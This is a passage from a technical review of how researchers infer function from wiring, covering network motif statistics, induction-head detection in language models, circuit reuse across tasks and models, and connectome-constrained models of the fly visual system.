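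Finally, a language model can help decide which results are worth attention. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, which would cost roughly $50 at 5 cents each. A language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed the top ten by hand and considered two interesting. In one, the prompt ended with a highway following "the North", and the model under study continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the prompt never mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river, but the researchers did not test that explanation and present the graph as a lead for further work.

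## Counting recurring wiring patterns

Programs that describe circuits rely on labels, which can be wrong and are laborious to check. A program that counts wiring patterns needs only a list of which nodes connect to which. If a pattern occurs much more often than expected by chance, it may exist because it is useful. Biologists have argued about that inference for over twenty years, and most of their objections apply to artificial networks too.

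### From a list of connections to a score

Milo and colleagues' method starts with a table M, in which Mᵢⱼ is 1 if node i connects to node j and 0 if it doesn't. The program takes each connection in turn, looks for a third node connected to either end, and records which of the 13 possible patterns the three nodes form. In the worm *C. elegans*, 252 neurons could form about 2.6 million groups of three, but with only 509 connections, most of these groups aren't linked, so the program skips them.

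The raw count means little, because a network with more connections tends to have more of almost every pattern. The program therefore compares the network with a set of randomised networks, called a null model. It makes each one by repeatedly picking two connections at random and exchanging their targets, as Milo and colleagues explain in their supplementary methods. Suppose a network contains X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z, which form a feed-forward loop, and also V→W. Exchanging the targets of X→Z and V→W gives X→W and V→Z. This breaks the loop but leaves every node with as many incoming and outgoing connections as before. The program skips swaps that would duplicate an existing connection and preserves the number of two-way connections at each node.

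After making 1,000 such networks, the program counts the patterns in each and calculates

z = (count in the real network − mean count in the random networks) / standard deviation of the random counts

The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* has 40 feed-forward loops, while its randomised versions have 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so z = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11. Milo and colleagues print 10, presumably because they calculated it before rounding the other figures. The worm has 125 loops, compared with 90 ± 10 in the random networks, so z is about 3.5. We would therefore expect roughly 90 of the worm's loops even without any preference for loops, and we can't tell from the score which 35 are the extra ones.

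Milo and colleagues treat z as a rough guide and set three conditions for calling a pattern a motif. Fewer than 1% of the random networks may contain it at least as often as the real network does, its count must exceed the random mean by more than 10%, and at least four copies must have no nodes in common. For four-node patterns, the random networks also keep the real network's counts of all three-node patterns. Otherwise, a four-node pattern could score highly only because it contains a common three-node pattern.

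Scores tend to rise with the size of the network, which makes them hard to compare. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, therefore introduced the significance profile, which divides each score by the overall size of all the scores:

SPᵢ = zᵢ / √(Σ zⱼ²)

If three patterns score 4, −3 and 0 in a small network and 40, −30 and 0 in a large one, both networks have the profile 0.8, −0.6 and 0. But the profile does not show how strong the evidence is. Scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0 would give the same profile, although differences that small could easily be due to chance.

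The best evidence in the 2002 article for a link between motifs and function comes from electronic circuits, whose purposes are known. Five forward-logic chips shared three motifs: the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan (two nodes that both connect to the same two targets) and the bi-parallel (one node that reaches a target through two intermediate nodes). Three digital fractional multipliers also shared the bi-fan, but their other two motifs were feedback loops of three and four nodes. The counts therefore separated the two kinds of circuit without any information about their purpose. But the worm's neurons have the same three motifs as the forward-logic chips, so similar counts can put networks in the same broad class without showing what any of them computes.

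### Counts in trained networks

In many artificial networks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Every pattern that such layers allow therefore occurs as often as possible, and shuffling the connections would not change the counts. Researchers first have to delete the weaker connections, and the counts depend on how they do it.

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, counted patterns of four and five nodes in small classifiers trained on two artificial datasets, one with a hierarchical structure and one with four independent groups of features. Before counting, they fitted a bell curve to the weights and dropped connections with weights near zero, which removed the majority. Training shaped the remaining patterns, but how the random starting weights were chosen also had a strong influence. Some patterns may therefore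 be common because of how the network started out rather than because the task requires them.

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) later studied much sparser networks in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*. They trained 350 networks to calculate the forces and torque that would move a simulated hawkmoth from one state to another. They alternately removed the smallest weights and retrained until each network had only 2% of its roughly 330,000 connections left. They compared each network with 1,000 random ones. Every pattern they counted had an average score well above 10 or well below −10. Chains, in which one unit connects to a second and the second to a third, were rare, and the other patterns were common.

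The 350 networks had similar scores although they started from different random weights. But they also shared a task, an architecture and a pruning method, any of which could explain the similarity. Zahn and colleagues suggest comparing their results with networks pruned at random. They leave the link between wiring and function to future work.

Their null model may partly explain this. It preserved the number of units and connections in each layer, but not the number of connections at each unit. Suppose 100 connections arrive at a layer of ten units. If each unit receives ten, there are 10 × 45 = 450 pairs of connections that converge on the same unit. If five units receive 20 each and the others none, there are 5 × 190 = 950. Pruning that leaves some units with many connections and others with few can therefore produce a very high convergence score, even if it doesn't matter which units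 connect to which.

The null model of Milo and colleagues avoids this problem by fixing the number of incoming and outgoing connections at each unit. But if connections in both the real and random networks run only from one layer to the next, this also fixes the count of every three-node pattern. The only possible patterns are chains, converging pairs and diverging pairs. A unit with p incoming and q outgoing connections is in the middle of p × q chains, at the end of p(p − 1)/2 converging pairs and at the start of q(q − 1)/2 diverging pairs, so the totals depend only on the values of p and q. The random networks therefore have the same counts as the real one, the standard deviation is zero, and z is undefined.

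The three-node scores that Zahn and colleagues report therefore result entirely from how the connections are distributed among the units. That distribution may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't show that pruned networks tend to combine signals in a particular way. Counts of larger patterns such as the bi-fan can still vary when p and q are fixed, so they would be more informative in these networks.

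### Building networks from chosen patterns

Researchers can also add a pattern to a network and observe what changes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, did this with two types of feed-forward loop. A loop is coherent if the direct route from X to Z and the indirect route through Y have the same effect on Z, and incoherent if one excites Z while the other inhibits it. The sign of the indirect route's effect is the product of the signs of its two weights.

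The team analysed 882,000 three-node motifs. These came from a database the team built, not from a survey of trained models, according to Zhang's account, *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks*. The team had started with networks produced by simulated evolution but found that these gave them too little control over the patterns. They compared the loops with a "collider", which has the same two connections into Z but none between X and Y.

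"Functional roles" in this article means properties such as the range of functions a motif can represent, the stability of its calculations, and its robustness to noise. Incoherent loops did better than coherent ones on these measures. In 97,240 training runs, networks with coherent loops tended to learn the steepest parts of the target function first, where noise could more easily distort what they learned. Networks with incoherent loops learned more evenly and were more robust to noise, both during and after training.

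Because the researchers chose the patterns themselves, this is better evidence that wiring affects behaviour than a count from finished networks would be. It could also help someone design a network. *Functional building blocks of neural networks* (2026) has a similar aim. It embeds mixtures of the 13 three-node patterns in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, to make the networks more robust or flexible. But someone who finds an incoherent loop in a trained image classifier can't work out what it computes from its inputs just by knowing that such loops tend to resist noise.

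### Patterns that arise without a purpose

Some patterns are absent only because the architecture rules them out. Of the 13 three-node patterns, nine contain a cycle or a two-way connection, and neither can occur in a feed-forward network. Their absence is not evidence about what training has produced, but a careless null model can make it look like a discovery. Take the chain A→B→C→D→E, with each node in its own layer. Swapping the targets of A→B and D→E gives A→E and D→B, and B, C and D now form a cycle. The original method allows this swap, so the random networks will contain some cycles while the real one has none. The resulting negative score would arise only because the randomization ignores the order of the layers.

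The same applies to attribution graphs of language models, in which influence runs from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later word back to an earlier one. These graphs can contain feed-forward loops, because a feature can affect a distant layer both directly and through the layers between. Testing whether the loops are unusually common would require random graphs that keep the order of layers and words. If features also tend to affect nearby layers more than distant ones, the null model should include that tendency.

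Physical distance raises this problem in brains. In a comment on the work of Milo and colleagues, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) pointed out that neighbouring neurons in the worm are more likely to connect than distant ones, but the swapping procedure ignores distance. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance and no rule favouring any particular pattern. This network still had significantly more feed-forward loops, bi-fans and bi-parallels than 2,000 randomised versions of it. Milo and colleagues had found the same three motifs in the worm.

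Artzy-Randrup and colleagues conclude that the worm's motifs are more likely to come from local clustering than from evolution selecting them for their functions. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they report only that the three scores exceeded 2, while the bi-parallel motif scores 20 in the worm. Clustering may therefore not explain the whole excess. The experiment does show that a high score rules out only the specific kind of randomness in the null model.

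The way a network grows can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, the researchers added nodes one at a time, and each new node attached preferentially to nodes that already had many connections. Feed-forward loops were always significantly overrepresented when all connections ran from older nodes to newer ones, but were significantly underrepresented when the directions were random, although neither rule selects loops for their function. Artificial networks don't usually grow this way, but their starting weights could also bias their patterns, as work by Zambra and colleagues suggests, and so could pruning.

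High counts can also come from many overlapping copies of a pattern, a problem that *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* (2022) tries to address with a different way of counting. If X connects to Y, and both connect to the same 50 units, the network has 50 feed-forward loops that all depend on the one connection from X to Y. Treating these as 50 separate cases in which training arrived at the same solution would be misleading. The requirement for four copies without shared nodes excludes only extreme cases, because a few separate loops elsewhere in the network would meet it.

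### One pattern, several computations

Even if training did produce a pattern because it is useful, the pattern may not have a single use. Take a feed-forward loop of ordinary units in which A excites B, and both A and B connect to C:

B = max(0, A − 1)
C = max(0, A + wB)

Unit B is active only when A exceeds 1. The weight w determines what B then does to C:

| A | B | C if w = 1 | C if w = −1 | C if w = −2 |
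|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With w = 1, the loop amplifies strong inputs. With w = −1, the output rises to 1 and stays there, so later units receive the same value for a strong input as for a very strong one. With w = −2, the output peaks at A = 1 and falls to zero by A = 2, so C responds to a band of medium inputs. A program that counts wiring patterns would record the same feed-forward loop in all three cases.

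Recording the signs of the weights would separate the first case, a coherent loop, from the second and third, which are both incoherent. But those two still compute different things. Even the exact weights aren't enough unless we know which inputs occur. If A never exceeds 1 on real data, B is always zero, so the loop does nothing and C equals A whatever w is.

Biologists have found the same problem in models of genes. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark modelled the bi-fan with about 30 differential equations (*Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, 2006). They compared how five variants, based on bi-fans reported in yeast, responded to steady inputs and pulses. One variant passed its inputs through to its outputs, another worked as a logical AND and a third as an OR. The AND and OR variants had the same wiring and signs, and differed only in whether a gene needed both of its inputs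 or just one. A change of bias made the same difference in the car detector. Ingram and colleagues conclude that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that working out what one does requires measuring how strongly and how quickly its parts interact.

*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015) covers all three-gene circuits in a simplified model where each gene is either on or off. These nearly 17 million circuits have 104 wiring patterns, counting those in which a gene acts on itself. The study defines a circuit's function as the patterns of activity it settles into from each possible starting state. Every wiring pattern could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of the 104 could perform more than a hundred. None of a pattern's functions was much more common than the others, so guessing the most likely one wouldn't work well.

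These numbers don't carry over directly to artificial networks. The genes in that model can combine their inputs by any on-off rule, including "one or the other but not both", which a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold can't compute. Circuits of such units would therefore have a narrower range of functions. But the activations of real units vary continuously, which allows distinctions such as that between saturation and a band.

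Wiring still limits what a circuit can do. In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) looked at the same 104 patterns but defined function more broadly, by how complex a circuit's dynamics are and how many different lengths of repeating cycle it can produce. They argue that wiring determines these properties but not the exact activity. The two results are compatible, but explaining a particular circuit requires knowing its function in the narrower sense. Repeating cycles also can't occur within a single pass of a feed-forward network.

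The functions that biologists assign to a pattern may also depend on time. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network reveals positive feedforward and negative feedback loops* (2026) tabulates coherent loops as delays or detectors of persistent signals, and incoherent loops mostly as pulse generators. A coherent loop can filter out a brief signal because Y takes time to build up and Z needs both X and Y. An image classifier computes each layer once per image, so it has no brief and lasting signals to distinguish. The same wiring must therefore do something else there, such as amplifying, saturating or selecting a band.

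Counts are more informative when they include more than the direction of each connection. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* (2005) reports that only two of the eight possible combinations of signs in a feed-forward loop are abundant in the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast. A count that ignored signs would have missed this difference. All eight combinations are equally stable in the study's analysis, so stability alone can't explain why these two are more common. Milo and colleagues note that their algorithm can handle several types of nodes and connections, so a program could count signed patterns, or patterns whose nodes have particular labels. But a search for unioning over cases would again depend on labels that include orientation.

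A pattern can be important even if its count is low. Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss functionally important patterns that aren't statistically significant. A network may need only one copy of a pattern and use it on many inputs. For example, a language model could rely on a handful of induction heads, which are attention heads that help it continue a sequence that has appeared before. A count of frequent patterns might miss them.

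## Recognising a known motif in a new place

People work out a motif's function once, and a program then finds further instances and gives them the same label. For example, a program with a description of an induction head can find even a single instance. Reusing a label takes much less work than starting from scratch, but the label is correct only if the new instance does the same job.

### How an induction head works

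Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with "Dursley". It completes any sequence of the form A B … A with B. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads in small transformers without MLPs and worked out their mechanism from the weights.

Any attention head does two separate calculations:

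attention = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x)
information moved from a token = W_OV x

Here x is the model's representation of the tokens, and softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1. The matrix W_QK determines which earlier tokens a token attends to, and W_OV determines what the head copies from them.

The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the position of B also stores the fact that A came just before. In the later layer, the induction head compares the second A with this stored information at every earlier position. It attends to B, where they match, and raises the model's score for B as the next token.

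A single attention head can't find an earlier A and copy the B that followed it, because its attention score for two positions depends only on what those positions contain, and B's position contains nothing about A until a head in an earlier layer copies it there. This explains why one-layer models never form induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each position could mix in the previous position's information when attention looks for matches. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that normally requires two layers.

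### Testing behaviour on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, which makes it easy to test for. A program generates 25 random tokens, repeats the sequence four times, and records where each head attends. Because the tokens are random, a head can't do well by knowing which words usually follow one another. For a sequence of n tokens shown twice, the prefix-matching score is

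score = (1/n) Σ A[t, t − n + 1]

where A[t, s] is the attention from position t to position s, and the sum covers every position t in the second copy. The same token appeared n positions earlier, so t − n + 1 is the position of the token that followed it. A perfect induction head scores 1. In Llama-3-8B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of heads score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98.

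A second score measures copying. The program calculates how much the head directly raises each token's logit and what share of the increase goes to the token the head attends to. Because it counts only direct effects, this score can be too low when later layers have to process the head's output. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps translate between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

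*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for identifying induction heads by prefix matching alone, because copying ability is spread over nearly all heads. But without a copying test, a head would also count as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current one earlier in the text and made that token less likely to be predicted.

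Neither score measures what else a head does. The test uses random tokens, which contain nothing to translate, so it would label the translation head an induction head and miss its more interesting function. Another head in the same model scored 0.94 on prefix matching and also recognised abstract patterns, such as a month followed by an animal. On these problems, about 65% of its attention went to earlier examples of the right pattern.

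### Testing the weights

A program can also look for the mechanism without running the model on any text. For copying, it combines W_OV with the matrices that turn tokens into representations (W_E) and representations into scores for the next token (W_U):

M = W_U W_OV W_E
copying score = Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|

Each entry of M is the effect that attending to one token has on the logit of another, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix should score close to 0, and a matrix with only positive eigenvalues scores 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, but the program can multiply M's factors in a different order to get a matrix that may be only 64 × 64 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

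Elhage and colleagues warn that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee copying. In a made-up example with two tokens, let

M = [4 3; −2 −1]

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1. But according to the second column, attending to the second token raises the first token's score by 3 and lowers the second token's score by 1. Copying is also common in heads that aren't induction heads. In a one-layer model, which can't contain induction heads, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy.

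To find the link between the two heads, Elhage and colleagues measure composition, meaning how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes. Induction heads mainly need K-composition, in which the earlier head affects what the later head matches against:

K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the researchers subtract the value expected for random matrices. The score doesn't depend on sign, so if every entry of W_QK changed sign, the later head would avoid matches instead of attending to them, but its score would stay the same.

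Olsson and colleagues therefore use a more specific test that keeps the sign:

matching score = trace(Σₖ pₖ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(k) W_E)

The sum covers all heads k in earlier layers, and pₖ is head k's average attention to the previous token. The trace adds up the diagonal entries, which give the effect on attention when the current token matches the token before the attended position. In small models, this score correlates well with prefix matching on random tokens.

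The test for K-composition with a previous-token head misses induction heads that pass the behavioural test but use a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of one such mechanism in GPT-2. At the second A, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position. The later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to B. The formulas also leave out MLPs, which can change the information on its way between the heads.

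Automatic tests can also contain programming errors. Elhage and colleagues later found that their software had reordered the matrices when calculating composition, which preserves eigenvalues but can change the norms they were using. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Even when both kinds of test agree, the standard description may be incomplete. In a comment published with the article by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised rules. An exact previous-token rule recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered only about 65% of the loss and matching two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of that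 head's contribution unexplained.

### Families of rotated units

In image classifiers, one labelled unit can help to label its relatives. The curve detectors belong to an equivariant family, in which each unit is a rotated copy of the others. If a is an earlier unit, b is a later one and T rotates both by the same angle, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the grid of weights also rotates. Suppose that someone has labelled a curve detector and the earlier curve detectors that feed it. To find the copy rotated by 90°, a program could replace each earlier unit with its own rotated copy, turn each 5×5 grid by 90°, and search the later layer for the unit whose weights fit best. That unit would get the same label with a new orientation. For the ten curve detectors, which are about 36° apart, the program would have to interpolate, because a square grid doesn't map onto itself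 at that angle.

Some families vary in size, colour or left-right direction. Olah and colleagues also found that one pattern of weights can serve two purposes. It builds detectors for different orientations from units without an orientation, and in reverse it merges oriented detectors into a unit that responds to all orientations. A program could search for both versions.

The researchers tested their account by training a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of several families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such families. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that a network that is equivariant as a whole can also have equivariant layers, under an assumption about how far a network's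 behaviour determines its parameters.

InceptionV1 is only partly symmetric, so some families are missing members. Rotated copies also become rarer in the middle layers, where left-right pairs are common, probably because photographs show dogs facing either way but rarely upside down. The program therefore has to choose which transformation to try. It should also test each new label on transformed images, in case the unit is an exception.

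### The same parts in other tasks

A motif's label is more useful if it stays correct when the model performs a different task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives someone a ring, and it should name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, the model reads a list of coloured objects and should give the colour of one of them. Among the 2% of attention heads that mattered most, 25 of 32 were common to both tasks.

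Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with "mover heads", which copy a word into the answer, but they use the repetition in opposite ways. In the names task, the second "Robert" activates inhibition heads that direct the mover heads away from that name. In the colours task, the second "pencil" helps other heads direct the mover heads towards the pencil's colour. The label "detects a repeated word", which describes what the motif responds to, is correct in both tasks, but "marks the word to ignore", which describes how the circuit uses that response, is correct only in the names task.

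The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The inhibition heads were active on them too, but they suppressed all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the names circuit. This is good evidence that part of the circuit does the same computation in both tasks. Other tasks share much less. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for completing years and for names share essentially no heads that do the same job in both.

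*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found the structure of an induction head used for a different job. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to continue the pattern. The heads carry forward the function "add one" instead of a token. Nine heads each contribute a different piece of the function. The paper found similar signs in Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral. A program that labelled any head with this two-step structure "copies the next token" would mislabel these heads.

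Searches on related tasks can also return different heads even when the tasks share a mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that make a model favour words from its context. Different relations between words gave different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core of heads whose effect carried over between relations.

### The same parts in other models

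If the same units appeared in every model, researchers could build a catalogue of labels and look up each new unit. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under favourable conditions, with five models that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron, they found the most similar neuron in each of the other models and calculated

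excess = mean over models of (best correlation − best correlation with random mixtures)

The correlations are measured over activations on 100 million tokens, and each random mixture combines the neurons of a single layer. In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

These few neurons are unusually useful for a catalogue because most have a clear meaning and they fall into a small number of families. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% remain universal from one stage of training to the next and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse. The models may also have more in common than the low share of universal neurons suggests, since they could represent the same features through different combinations of neurons, which this comparison would miss.

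Attention heads recur more often, though less reliably in the middle of a model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models up to 50 times each and matched each head with the one in each new copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Some of the scores in early layers may be high because heads there also resemble one another. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model, so a catalogue might lack some of the most important ones. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more stable.

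A head can also lose its label during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied an attention test to three models with about a billion active parameters at several points in their training. Induction heads formed within about the first 2% of training, but the heads that passed the test early on overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some early induction heads later attended mainly to the first token and stopped contributing to induction. Others became detectors of repeated tokens, which still helped with induction but no longer passed the test.

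The induction motif recurs across models much more reliably than the particular heads that implement it. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they studied with more than one layer, and specially modified models could form them with only one. A program should therefore rerun the test for induction heads on each new model or training stage instead of copying a list of labelled heads. This takes little extra labour, because nobody has to work out the mechanism again.

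### Motifs that nobody has described

The tests from 2022 look for heads that attend to the next token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models also have concept induction heads, which copy whole words. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token induction head about to copy the word attends to "w". A concept induction head instead attends to "wing", where the model is more likely to have stored the meaning of the whole word.

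To find these heads, the researchers needed a new test. They took a head's output from a prompt in which the word had appeared before, inserted it into a prompt in which it hadn't, and measured the effect on the word's second token:

concept score = average of [P(second token | head inserted) − P(second token)]

Each head's output was inserted one position before a word's first token, so a head that carried only the next token should have had little effect on the word's second token. The heads with the highest concept scores overlapped little with the token induction heads. Removing these high-scoring heads from Llama-2-7B reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on literal copying. With its token induction heads removed instead, the model failed to copy nonsense and paraphrased meaningful sentences it was asked to copy. The separation was less clear in Pythia, one of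 the four models tested.

Automation can make a list of known functions much longer. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored the heads of six language models for 20 predefined operations using only the weights, and found heads that earlier studies of the same operations had missed. Searches like this save most of the repeated work, but someone has to define each operation first. About 97% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score below 0.3 on the prefix-matching test, and these low scores give little information about what those heads do.

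## What connectomics shows about inferring function from wiring

When part of a network matches no known motif, a researcher can still try to work out its function from its connections. Neuroscientists have faced this problem since 1986, when they published the first connectome, or map of neural connections, which covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They now have connectomes of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, whose brain has about 139,000 neurons, and can record from some of those neurons to test predictions made from the wiring.

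### What a connectome contains

To make a connectome, researchers slice a brain thinly and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron and finds its synapses, the contacts through which it sends chemical signals to other neurons. People then correct the software's errors. The result is a large table, mostly zeros, of how many synapses each neuron makes onto every other neuron.

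Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review what this table leaves out. A synapse count is only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another, and it doesn't show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Software can predict from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases, but it makes mistakes, and in the fly one such chemical can either excite or inhibit depending on the receiving cell. The table also omits electrical connections between neurons. Because it is a snapshot, it doesn't show how learning changes the connections or how the brain's chemical state alters a circuit's behaviour.

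Neuroscientists disagree about how much these gaps matter. At a Columbia University event in 2012, Sebastian Seung argued that a connectome could give insight into the computations behind perception and memory. J. Anthony Movshon replied that even a complete map wouldn't explain how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts the debate and reports that it continues. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in Nature Methods, holds that fly connectomes already show that function can be predicted from structure. Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that in most of the studies they review, the wiring was necessary but not sufficient.

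Some of this disagreement is about the word "function", because wiring is not equally good evidence for response, computation and use claims.

### Predicting activity from wiring and a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network in which each unit stands for a real neuron. It covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways, arranged in 721 repeating columns that together cover the central part of what one eye sees. Two units connect only if the connectome contains synapses between the corresponding neurons, and the weight of the connection is

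w = s × α × N

N is the number of synapses and s is the sign, +1 or −1, which the researchers inferred from data on gene activity. The unknown α is the strength of a single synapse, and all connections between the same two cell types share it. Ten synapses from one Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five from another Mi1 cell to a T4 cell. But they could be stronger or weaker than ten synapses from a Tm3 cell to a T4 cell, because Tm3-to-T4 connections have their own α. Each cell type also has an unknown resting voltage and an unknown reaction speed. Because cells of the same type share these values, a model with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections has only 734 unknown numbers.

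The researchers found values for these numbers by training the model to estimate how each part of a video was moving. A small decoder read the motion from the model's current activity. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with earlier ones, which the decoder could not do, so the fly model had to do it. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models and compared the ten that did best on the task with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the ten models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly picked out T4 and T5, the first cells in the pathway that respond to a particular direction of motion, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding them don't. Among other errors, the best group of models predicted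 the opposite of the real response for one cell type, Tm4.

The researchers removed some of the information to find out which of it mattered. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for light or dark, but not for direction. Models given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, did poorly even after training. The signs of the connections were essential for predicting the preference for light or dark. Connections between individual cells were enough to predict whether a cell is sensitive to direction, but not which direction it prefers.

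The study also tested whether a motif predicts function. A cell can detect direction only if it receives input from several columns in an asymmetric arrangement. The researchers found this motif in 19 cell types, but the models predicted that only 12 of them are sensitive to direction. If the models are right, assigning functions from the motif alone would mislabel the other seven.

This result is easy to overstate because the researchers supplied the circuit's function themselves. Decades of experiments had shown that the circuit detects motion, so they chose that as the model's task, and the model then predicted what each cell contributes. With an unfamiliar circuit, they would have had to guess the task. Even here the chosen task was incomplete, since the fly's visual system does much more than detect motion.

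Models with the correct task and wiring also arrived at different mechanisms. In some of the 50 models, the cell type T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, or to no particular direction. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the realistic models did best, but only slightly. The upward and downward models differed in two types of inhibitory cell that feed T4c. In the upward models Mi4 preferred light and Mi9 preferred dark, and in the downward models these preferences were reversed. A researcher who measured only T4c could therefore discard the wrong models and infer from the remaining ones how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

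Lappalainen and colleagues suspected the method worked partly because fly neurons connect to few others. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they built a copy with the same connections, trained it on the same task, and compared the activations of matching neurons. When they matched only which neurons connect, the median correlation was 0.85 with 10% of possible connections present but 0.38 with 80%. When they also gave the copy a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

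### Predicting what unrecorded cells respond to

It is harder to predict a cell's function before anyone has recorded from it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) attempted this for a group of cells called Dm3. Researchers had known about Dm3 since 1970 but had never published a recording of the cells' responses to visual stimuli.

Dm3 cells get most of their input from Tm1 cells, and there is one Tm1 cell for each point in the hexagonal grid of the fly's compound eye. Earlier recordings had shown that a Tm1 cell responds to an area about one grid point wide. For a given Dm3 cell, Seung mapped the Tm1 cells that connect to it onto the grid, along with the number of synapses from each. If a Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs, this map shows which part of the image it responds to. The maps were strips about four times as long as wide. They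 had three orientations, one for each type of Dm3 cell, matching the three main axes of the grid. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to lines or edges at its own orientation.

Dm3 cells send signals to three types of TmY cell, and the same method gave three orientations for these types too. Dm3 cells mostly connect to cells with a different preferred orientation, and probably inhibit them. TmY cells mostly connect to others of their own type, and probably excite them. Neuroscientists had proposed both motifs for the mammalian visual cortex more than 40 years earlier. The inhibition could make cells more selective for orientation, and the excitation could help complete a faint or interrupted contour.

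To predict how stimuli outside a cell's strip would affect it, Seung followed pathways with two steps and estimated their strength as

strength(A → B → C) = (share of B's input synapses from A) × (share of C's input synapses from B)

If 20% of B's input comes from A and 10% of C's input comes from B, the strength of the path from A to C through B is 2%. These predictions are less certain than those for the strips, because many pathways overlap. Where some excite and others inhibit, we can't tell from the wiring which effect is larger.

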